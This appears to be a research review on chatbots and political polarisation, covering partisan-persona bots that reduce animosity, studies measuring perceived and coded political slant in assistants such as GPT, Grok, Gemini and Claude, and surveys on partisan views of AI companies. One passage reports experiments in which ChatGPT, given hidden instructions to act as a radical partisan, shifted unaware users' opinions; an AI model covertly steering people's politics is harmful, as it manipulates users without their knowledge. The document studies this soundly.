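Kim and colleagues attribute their results to violated expectations. People expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree. They treat a speaker who meets this expectation as one more example of the party and learn nothing new. If the speaker violates it, they have to think harder about the individual and may reconsider how closely party and opinion go together.

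Self-categorisation theory predicts something similar, because people think less in terms of party when party is a poor fit for what they see. One person who sides with the other party can make party a much worse guide to opinion. In the earlier example, two Democrats rated a proposal 2 and 3 and two Republicans rated it 7 and 8, so the ratio of cross-party to within-party differences was 5. The ratio would fall to 1 if the Republican who gave it 7 had given it 3, or if the Democrat who gave it 3 had given it 7.

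On average, the two unexpected conversations shrank the gap by 2.7 points more than the two expected ones. Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is exploratory. There is also a simpler explanation for the result. People may just like whoever agrees with them and extend some of that feeling to the party the bot speaks for. A Republican bot that agreed with a Democrat would then make them warmer toward Republicans, and a Democratic bot that disagreed would make them cooler toward Democrats, whether or not the bot's view surprised them.

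Issues that divide the parties less sharply can help tell these explanations apart, because agreement from the other side should be less surprising on them. Kim and colleagues treat the economy as such an issue. The agreeing out-party bot shrank the gap by 6.0 points among people who had chosen the economy and by 4.8 points among everyone else, the opposite of what the surprise explanation predicts. The disagreeing own-party bot fits that explanation better, with 2.4 points on the economy and 3.5 on other topics. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so surprise remains plausible but has little evidence specifically in its favour.

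Bots with opinions unexpected for their party had less consistent effects among Republicans. Both unexpected versions reduced affective polarisation among Democrats, but a Republican bot that disagreed with Republicans had no detectable effect on theirs. A Democratic bot reduced Republicans' affective polarisation about as much when it disagreed with them (3.2 points) as when it agreed (3.7 points). For Republicans, hearing from a polite Democratic bot may have mattered more than the bot's opinions.

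When asked whether the bot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, 27% of participants also gave the wrong answer, including 46% of those whose own party's bot disagreed. The bots had instructions to stay respectful, which probably made their disagreement easy to miss. Kim and colleagues reran the analysis without the people who got it wrong. The effect of the out-party bot that agreed grew to 6.1 points, and the effect of the own-party bot that disagreed stayed at 3.1. The effect of the out-party bot that disagreed fell from 3.0 to 1.8 and was no longer significant. This supports the surprise account, but the rerun excluded almost half of one group and hardly anyone from the baseline, so the people left in each group may no longer be comparable.

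Kim and colleagues also gave the disagreeing bots an extra instruction to correct people's tendency to overestimate how much members of each party think alike. Some of what looks like an effect of disagreement may therefore come from this correction.

### Avoiding people, avoiding chatbots

Participants in these experiments talk to the out-party because researchers pay them to. Elsewhere, many people avoid such conversations, and those people may have the most to gain from them. *Breaking the Bubble* (Blattner and Rasocha, 2025), which reports a field experiment in Brazil, found that the most hostile partisans avoid interacting with the other side.

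In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would be more willing to talk to a chatbot representing the opposing party than to a person from that party. In the first of five studies, which had 3,960 American participants in total, 608 people made a series of choices between a three-minute chat about immigration and a number of minutes spent reflecting on their own death. Half expected to chat with a live member of the opposing party and half with an AI that represented a typical member. The researchers adjusted the number of minutes after each choice until the participant found the two options about equally bad. Participants had to go through with their final choice, which discouraged exaggeration.

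On average, people accepted 9.65 minutes of contemplating death to avoid a human from the out-party, and 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so the typical participant hardly cared whether the partner was human. The large gap in the averages comes mostly from a minority who accepted far more time to avoid a person. The chat itself lasted three minutes, so the medians also suggest that many people simply chose the shorter task. An AI partner might still make a real difference to the minority, but they weren't necessarily the most partisan people, because the advantage of the AI did not vary detectably with political extremity.

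### What the conversations changed

In the second study, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked to an out-party bot for ten minutes about environmental policy, with instructions to learn how the other side thinks. Their warmth toward the out-party rose by 4.3 points. They had also rated their own agreement with six statements about environmentally friendly habits, from 1 to 5, and guessed how the other party would answer. Lira Luttges and colleagues put the same six statements to the bots:

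| | Actual average | Other party's guess before the chat | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots exaggerated their party's views, with the Republican bot expressing less concern about the environment than real Republicans and the Democratic bot expressing more than real Democrats. But Democrats had underestimated Republicans' concern so much that even an exaggerated bot was closer to the truth, and their average error fell from 1.68 points to 1.05. Republicans improved less, from 0.70 to 0.54. Their average guess had been almost correct, so an exaggerated bot could have made their beliefs less accurate. It probably didn't because individual Republicans had often guessed too high or too low, and the bot was still closer to the truth than the typical guess. Everyone in this study talked to a party bot, so some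 of the improvement might come from answering the same questions twice.

The third study had proper comparison groups. Democrats who spent ten minutes with a Republican bot then rated Republicans at 29 on the thermometer, compared with 17 among those who spent the time debating cats versus dogs with a chatbot or playing Space Invaders.

The fourth study, which measured behaviour, had 1,069 participants talk for five minutes with either an out-party bot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the out-party and three minutes of thinking about death, and again had to do what they chose. After the cats-and-dogs bot, 61% chose the conversation, compared with 67% after the out-party bot. The increase was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, although its size did not differ reliably between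 the parties. This is probably the most encouraging result of the five, because it suggests that talking to a bot can lead people toward human contact instead of replacing it.

The last study tested whether the warmth lasts. In it, 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat. Right afterward, those who had talked to the Republican bot were 9.75 points warmer toward Republicans than those who had debated cats and dogs. A week later the difference was about 1 point, which could be chance. Averages are unreliable here because many participants rated Republicans near zero, and an analysis based on rank order suggests that about a fifth of the effect survived. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled this follow-up with one from the third study, the remaining effect was largest among the more extreme half of partisans, but they had not planned that analysis. They suggest that people could repeat the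 conversations, though nobody knows yet whether that would make the warmth last.

These gains are surprising given research on conversations between people. In a study that Lira Luttges and colleagues cite, Democrats and Republicans who told each other about their perfect day became less polarised, but those who discussed their disagreements did not. Lira Luttges and colleagues think politics is easier to discuss with an AI because it can't judge anyone. However, they asked participants to find out what the other side thinks, which is easier than arguing about it. In the last two studies, they also told the bots to be warm, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view and to admit where their own party gets things wrong, and a person who followed those instructions might do well too.

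Other designs have been less successful. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view on a political issue, either with a chatbot that took the opposite side or alone in an essay. Overall, the chatbot was no better than the essay at improving feelings toward people on the other side. It worked best when people defended their own view. Only 58 participants wrote essays, too few to reliably detect a modest advantage for the chatbot.

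### Party member or source of information

In the usual account of contact, someone who gets on well with one Republican ends up liking Republicans a little more. For this account to apply to the bot, participants would have to treat it as a kind of party member. They might instead have treated it as a source of information about what people in the party think.

The experiments encouraged people to see the chatbot as a source of information. Kim and colleagues' experiment opened with a claim about what many party members think, and its largest effect was on where people thought the out-party stood. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked participants to learn about the other side and, in the third study, to play a policy researcher. The bots in their last two studies had instructions not to pretend to be human.

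People seem able to take information from a chatbot with opposing politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans chatbots that checked political headlines using left-leaning or right-leaning news sources. Participants' trust in the headlines moved toward the bot's verdict, even when its politics differed from theirs or its verdict was wrong. The bot's politics made a difference only when the headline also came from the other side, in which case an opposing bot that correctly called it true raised trust less.

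Lira Luttges and colleagues also favour information as the explanation. They had a language model score 4,012 conversations and found that the party bots differed from the cats-and-dogs bots mainly in how much they contradicted stereotypes (2.83 against 1.33 on a five-point scale). Differences in empathy and friendliness were smaller. But under the scoring rules, any bot that didn't represent a social group got a 1, so the cats-and-dogs bots could hardly have scored higher. The better evidence is that Democrats whose beliefs about Republicans became more accurate also warmed to them more. Republicans became about 3.5 points warmer toward Democrats, but how much they warmed was unrelated to how much they learned. A friendly conversation with a bot that spoke as a Democrat may have been enough to make them warmer.

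A party label may also be what lets a conversation change how people feel about a group. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran an experiment with 811 Americans in which a chatbot with no party tried to persuade people to take a middle position on aid to Ukraine. Their opinions became more moderate, and the effect was still detectable a month later, but most measures of how they felt about people who disagreed with them hardly changed. Kim and colleagues found changes in feelings but not in opinions. The comparison is only suggestive, because Walter's bot tried to change people's positions and most of Kim and colleagues' bots did not.

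Chatbots can change people's political opinions without a partisan label. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, report two experiments, with 1,035 participants, in which chatbots that argued against people's most polarised views made those views more moderate. In another experiment, ChatGPT had hidden instructions to respond as a radical Democrat or a radical Republican. Participants did not know the model might be biased, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, and GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that members of both parties moved toward its assigned side. Warning people of a bias can reduce this influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT was less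 persuasive when participants saw a brief message that it favoured the opposing party.

If people treat a bot as a party member, social identity theory should apply fairly directly, even though the bot has no party loyalty. The results only partly fit the theory. An objection from a fellow party member should carry weight, but it had no detectable effect on Republicans' positions and only a small effect on Democrats'. The most typical members should also have the most influence. Participants rated the unexpected bots as less accurate voices of their party than the expected bots, but the unexpected bots changed participants' feelings more.

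If people treat a bot as a source of information, social identity theory still explains why they care what Republicans think, but it explains less about how they respond to the bot. The accuracy of what the bot tells them then matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues' agreeing bot endorsed whatever the participant had written, so a Republican bot would have supported a Democrat's view "from the viewpoint of many Republicans" even if few Republicans shared it. When people then placed the out-party 11 points closer to themselves, some were correcting a misperception, but others may have been acquiring one. The experiment didn't compare their guesses with what party members thought.

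Researchers could separate the two readings by giving everyone the same facts about the out-party, through a bot that speaks as a member of that party for some participants and through a neutral bot or a page of text for others. The text comparison matters because, in Walter's second experiment, on immigration, a written list of arguments moderated people's opinions about as well as a chatbot or a paid human persuader did. If the party bot produced more warmth than the text, that would be good evidence that people respond to it as a member of the party.

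## How people judge which political side an assistant is on

The chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment named their party in the first message. ChatGPT and Claude don't, so users who wonder which side an assistant is on have to work it out from its answers. If a reply about the death penalty dwells on wrongful convictions and never mentions victims' families, one user might conclude that the assistant leans left, while another might think the reply was fair.

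Some researchers measure an answer's perceived slant by asking readers which way it leans. Others code the content, sorting answers by the arguments or positions in them, regardless of readers' perceptions.

### Asking readers which way an answer leans

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on topics including gun control, school vouchers and tariffs. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of the answers, an average of 18 each. The participants saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names.

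Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* quotes Grimmer as saying that participants judged which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction. The researchers used these judgements to calculate an average slant for each model, with negative numbers for a lean toward the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02.

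Suppose that each judgement counts as −1 if the reader thinks an answer leans left, +1 if right and 0 if neither. If 30 out of 100 readers say left, 13 say right and 57 say neither, the score is (13 − 30) / 100 = −0.17, which is a lean to the left even though most readers saw no slant. A score near zero could mean that nobody saw any slant or that equal numbers saw it in opposite directions. The results by topic reduce this ambiguity a little. Readers thought o3 leaned toward the Democrats on 27 of the 30 topics and toward neither party on the other three. They thought Gemini leaned toward the Democrats on six topics, toward the Republicans on three and toward neither on 21.

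When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that executions give people no second chance. Harrison (2025) notes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that the answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* that readers found Gemini's answer neutral and thought the one from Amazon's Nova leaned fairly far right.

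Nova's answer was unusual. Readers, including many Democrats, placed nearly all the models left of centre overall. According to Harrison, people in both parties saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times as large as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

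The parties mainly disagreed about how strong the lean was. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. When Hall and his colleagues repeated the exercise with the major models of late summer 2025, Republicans again saw a stronger left lean, but Democrats still saw a left lean in three of the five models. This time readers put xAI's Grok furthest to the left, and Gemini was the only model without a noticeable lean.

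All of these models are now old (OpenAI had reached GPT-6.1 by October 2026), so the scores are better evidence of how people judge slant than of which assistants are slanted today.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Westwood and colleagues also instructed models to take a neutral stance, and readers then saw less slant in the answers. Polarization Research Lab reports that the drop was particularly large among Republicans, who had seen the most slant before. The new answers contained more words like "balance", "complex" and "careful". For example, a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and ended with the statement that the country had reached no consensus. Readers also thought the neutral answers were higher quality.

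The instruction changed both the arguments and the vocabulary, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed to this effect. If most of the effect comes from cautious wording, a model could seem neutral by adding "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided argument.

Accounts differ on who became more interested in using a model when its answers were neutral. Harrison describes a gain among users in general, while the paper's abstract reports a modest increase among Republicans. Both could be true, since a rise among Republicans alone would lift the overall average, but the Republican increase is the safer conclusion. The finding is also based on what people said they might do, which they may not have done.

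In the late-summer test, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that readers scored as unslanted higher in quality than answers leaning their own way. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an assistant that echoes their politics. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people called an answer slanted because they already thought it was bad.

### Counting the arguments in an answer

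In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, which says it built Arya on "conservative principles". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

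These figures depend heavily on how the Post asked. It limited the models to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critical replication on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the Post's instructions and then removed its conditions one by one. This is how the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments changed:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
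|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes a question about whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. In the Post's test, a model that only argued against conquest counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably agree with it. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the American economy. The Post's method counts that as balance, but a reader might find it stranger than an answer that simply opposed conquest.

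An answer can also give both sides and still favour one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* rescored the answers under a stricter rule that counted any preference between the sides. By that measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. AI models did this scoring, which is a weakness because Westwood and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting which answers people will see as biased. But one of the AI judges agreed with the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers, so it was probably reliable at the simpler job of identifying which arguments an answer contained.

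Coded content and perceived slant can therefore differ in either direction. Someone who codes an answer for its arguments may miss its tone, or that it spends five sentences on one side and one on the other. Readers notice these things, but they may not notice a missing argument if they have never heard it or would never accept it. By both methods, Gemini is close to neutral and OpenAI's models lean left. The results differ for DeepSeek, whose models seemed roughly neutral to readers in early 2025 but gave one-sided answers most of the time in 2026. However, the two studies used different versions of DeepSeek's models, and the word limit probably raised the 2026 figure.

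In the newest test, run before the November 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, says Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made only a limited difference. Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

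OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Few users would ask so insistently, either, but anyone who did would get a much clearer sign of an assistant's side than from an essay on tariffs. The result for Grok is also hard to reconcile with readers' view of it a year earlier as the furthest left of the major models. Grok may have changed, or it may make left-leaning arguments about policy and still recommend Republican candidates. Its sources could have contributed, since it drew on a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers.

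### Tests from Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland

All the research above uses American issues and American ideas of left and right. Results from Europe are more mixed. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models around that year's Swedish parliamentary election. Researchers gave the models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. They classified the position taken in each of about 148,000 texts and compared it with the parties' positions. Most models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and showed no clear preference for any party. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender.

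The models landed a little further left on a Danish test. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that several widely used models all came out at or left of the centre on a candidate test from the 2022 general election.

The Danish and Swedish results may differ because the parties differ, but the type of test could matter as much. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares 66 models on two Swiss tests. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, all 66 agreed more with parties on the left than with those on the right. They looked more centrist on questions from actual Swiss votes. The questionnaire contains general statements, while a real proposal comes with costs and details that give a model reasons not to support it.

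Readers in different countries might also disagree about whether the same text is partisan. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that government health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the United States, but that conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept it. An answer in favour of it could therefore seem partisan to an American reader but not to a Canadian one. The three European tests can't confirm this, because they measured the models' positions, not readers' impressions.

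### What comes from the text and what comes from the reader

Readers in Westwood and colleagues' study didn't know which company's model had written an answer, so they can't have been reacting to a brand. They could have been reacting to the text, their own politics or both, and comparing the parties helps to separate these. Suppose Republicans give a model a score of −0.25 and Democrats give it −0.09. The midpoint is −0.17, and each party is 0.08 away from it. Both parties read the same kind of answers, so that distance must come from the readers. The midpoint probably comes mostly from the text, but it would also include any assumption both parties share, such as a belief that AI is generally liberal.

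If the text had no lean and readers did all the work, the scores in this example would be −0.08 and +0.08, with each party seeing a bias against itself. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), demonstrated it with news coverage of a massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Lebanon. Lebanese militiamen had entered the camps in 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed bitterly about how responsible Israel was. The researchers showed 36 minutes of American network news to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. This is how each group saw it:

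| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues found evidence for two mechanisms. First, partisans perceive or remember different content, which is why the groups gave such different estimates of the favourable and unfavourable references. Second, they hold the same content to different standards, so a person who is sure that one side is right will think an even-handed report is too kind to the other. Both mechanisms seem to matter, because the groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for how much favourable and unfavourable content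 people had perceived. Students who considered themselves well informed saw more bias against their own side, which suggests that learning about an issue doesn't stop partisans from seeing coverage as biased against them.

An assistant that states each side's case without choosing could therefore annoy both sides. But this doesn't seem to be mainly what happened in Westwood and colleagues' study. Under the hostile media effect, the two sides should disagree about the direction of the bias. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed, which is good evidence that something in the answers made them seem left-leaning. The effect could still explain why Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did.

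In the original study, the neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli group than to the pro-Arab one on every measure, so the coverage might really have been unfavourable to Israel. Vallone and colleagues warn against this conclusion because only the less knowledgeable neutral students shared the pro-Israeli view, while those who knew about as much as a typical partisan were midway between the two camps. By the same logic, a bipartisan majority that sees a left lean could be wrong.

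The agreement between the parties might also be weaker among people with more at stake. Before the 1982 study, Vallone and colleagues had supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan rate articles after the 1980 presidential election, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few participants felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over. Americans who rate answers about school vouchers for a survey may not feel strongly either. A Democrat in the middle of an argument about abortion might react differently to an answer from ChatGPT that gives both sides.

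*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) raises another problem with crowd ratings: people may answer insincerely to send a partisan message. Some Republicans might have exaggerated the left lean for this reason, making the parties look further apart than they are. But insincerity is a poor explanation for why Democrats also saw a left lean.

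Outside an experiment, people usually know which assistant they are using, and its name could affect their judgement, as the newspaper labels did in Eiser's experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), who found ChatGPT less persuasive after a warning of bias, also found that among people who received no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. These people knew they were judging ChatGPT, so their answers could reflect its text, its reputation or their views of OpenAI. Readers who know that Musk owns Grok might see less of a left lean in its answers than people did when its name was hidden.

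### Accurate answers that seem slanted

Democrats who say that an answer leans left may just recognise an argument that their own party makes, without thinking the answer is wrong. If the evidence on a question supports the Democratic position, an assistant that reports it accurately could seem left-leaning to everyone. The Decoder makes this objection to the Post's test, noting that some of the right-leaning positions in it conflict with scientific consensus.

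Westwood and colleagues don't believe the problem explains their results, for two reasons. Their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and members of both parties and independents saw slant on many of those topics. The first reason is fairly convincing, because two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it. The second is weaker, because people in both parties could recognise the same accurate statement as something a Democrat would say.

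Tariffs are a harder case, since they were among the 30 topics and their economic effects are largely a factual matter. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that ample evidence shows tariffs tend to do harm, and that most Republicans cited it proudly before Donald Trump. An assistant that repeated the same evidence for 15 years would have seemed conservative at first and liberal later.

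The researchers caution that perceived slant is only one of several things a company should consider. Hall told Harrison that answers users find neutral may not be factually correct, and vice versa. He and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear, and he suspects that the tone of someone who is "just telling you the facts" might come across as biased. Trying too hard to seem neutral can also produce very bad answers. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's habit of tweeting memes had done more harm to society, and it replied that both were bad and that people had to decide for themselves.

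## What surveys show about party, trust and AI companies

Westwood and colleagues asked people to judge answers without telling them the source. Outside a study, people also form opinions of ChatGPT or Grok from the news, its owner's reputation and what they have asked it. Opinion surveys can show whether those views split along party lines. If AI had become a marker of party identity in the United States, Democrats and Republicans with similar jobs and education should still differ in how they see it, and perhaps in whether they use it.

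### Whether people think chatbots take sides

No large survey of a random sample of Americans seems to have asked which party chatbots favour. The best direct evidence comparing the parties is still DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against them.

The closest question in a general poll appears in Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral*. In June 2025, the company asked 1,000 adults whether they would describe generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, as a "neutral" tool. About 39% said no, because it comes with a set of assumptions however people use it. Another 35% said yes, because everything depends on how people use it, and 26% were unsure. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the lead for "no" could be chance.

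The question also doesn't specify a direction of bias, so people who said no might have been thinking of liberal, commercial or American assumptions. Others might have said yes even though they believe ChatGPT leans left by default, because they consider it neutral if it will argue for the other side on request.

Power 107's *Poll* describes a June survey of 2,585 American voters for the news outlet The Center Square. Fifty-seven percent had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, and answers were fairly similar across parties. If perceived left-wing bias were the main reason for this distrust, Republicans should have been clearly more distrustful than Democrats. But the question combined accuracy with bias, so some people may have been worried only about made-up facts.

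People who use chatbots seem to trust them more. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, cites October 2025 interviews by the research group CNTI in which chatbot users generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. MRC worries that users don't recognise the slant in what they read, which may be true of some. There is also a selection effect, because people who distrust chatbots often avoid them. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 45% of non-users said a major reason they didn't use chatbots was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information.

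People can also trust AI with some kinds of information and not others. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 46% of Americans expect AI to help people understand complicated subjects, but only 22% expect it to help them tell which claims about the government are true.

### How the parties came to differ over AI companies

Republicans and Democrats do disagree about the companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in America. In 2024, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and Axios reports that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

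As with the feeling thermometer, a change in the gap doesn't tell us who moved. A series of Pew questions suggests that both parties did. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 that repeated two questions from 2024. This is how many people said they had little or no confidence (each party includes independents who lean toward it):

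| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

Distrust of the companies was 59% among all adults in both years, even though Republicans had become more confident in them and Democrats less.

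The change in the second row is larger and easier to explain. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so people were probably judging the government as much as its approach to AI. Views of the companies could have changed for a similar reason if people had come to associate them with Trump.

These differences are also recent. For several years, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and in mid-2025 about half of each party felt that way. Concern about AI has shifted between the parties too quickly to be a settled part of either one's identity.

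Democrats and Republicans still share many concerns about AI. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters doubt that the people who run AI companies will put society's interests first. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the share was larger among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (53%).

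The same survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. The Annenberg researchers emphasise that this was the smallest gap of any issue they tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Even so, naming two politicians turned a moderate disagreement about AI into a very large one. People may have had no view on how Harris would regulate AI and just picked the candidate they preferred.

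### Judging the owner and judging the answers

Republicans see a stronger left-wing slant in the models' answers than Democrats do, yet they give most AI companies better ratings. This may be because people judge a company by its owner and political ties, and judge its models' answers separately.

The complaints from each side fit this explanation. Brookings notes that conservatives have objected to ideological bias in the chatbots, while liberals have objected to how close technology executives have become to the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, apologised for "too much censorship" on Meta's platforms, and Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump a plaque on a gold base. But Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. So a Republican could see the companies moving toward their side while the chatbots' answers stayed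 much the same.

Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions about AI, which they answered by speaking into a microphone. Their opinions of Grok depended less on the chatbot itself than on their existing feelings about its owner, Elon Musk. Readers who didn't know which answers were Grok's had earlier placed it further left than its competitors, although Musk is not known for left-wing views.

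Early in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people judge AI companies by the companies' politics, Republicans should favor OpenAI over Anthropic more than Democrats do. The poll is consistent with this. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that AI firms had all shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic".

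But a 1-point gap doesn't show much of a Democratic preference. The gap could be small because two effects nearly cancel out. If Republicans now rate any AI company 12 points higher than Democrats do, as they do OpenAI, then the dispute would have lowered Anthropic's rating among Republicans by about 11 points relative to Democrats. The gap could also be small because many people know little about Anthropic. Most of Slingshot's respondents didn't know enough about individual AI companies to tell them apart. The overall score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

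People also disagree about the owners' politics. Fox News reports that media watchdogs have pointed to deep Democratic ties among leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If most Republicans believed this about OpenAI, their better opinion of the company would be more puzzling.

A simpler explanation is that a company's reputation depends on many things besides politics. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans. People who are less worried about their jobs might think better of OpenAI even if they dislike what ChatGPT writes about abortion. Republicans may also rarely see the slant if they mostly ask ChatGPT about other subjects. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news.

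It is therefore plausible that people judge a chatbot's answers separately from the company that owns it. This would explain opinions of Grok particularly well, but none of these polls tested it directly. To do that, researchers would need to ask the same people to rate a company, its leaders and some of its chatbot's answers, with the company's name hidden for half of them. If people do judge the two separately, a Republican's opinion of OpenAI should not predict much about how slanted they find an unlabelled answer from ChatGPT, but seeing the name might change their rating.

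### Who uses AI at work

Republicans have a better opinion of AI companies, but Democrats use AI more at work. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys of American workers. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans said they used AI in their role at least a few times a week. By the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans said so. The gap grew from 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points but shrank in relative terms, with the Democratic share going from 38% higher than the Republican share to 24% higher.

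This difference in use disappeared when Bloom and Makridis compared people with the same level of education in similar industries and occupations. Education did much of the work. In their sample, 57% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans had at least a college degree. Suppose that 36% of graduates and 17% of everyone else used AI frequently, regardless of party. Frequent use would then be:

- Democrats: 0.57 × 36% + 0.43 × 17% = 27.8%
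- Republicans: 0.30 × 36% + 0.70 × 17% = 22.7%

These two rates of use are invented, but they show how a gap almost identical to the real one can arise without party affecting whether anyone uses AI. In some of the models that also controlled for occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more than comparable Democrats.

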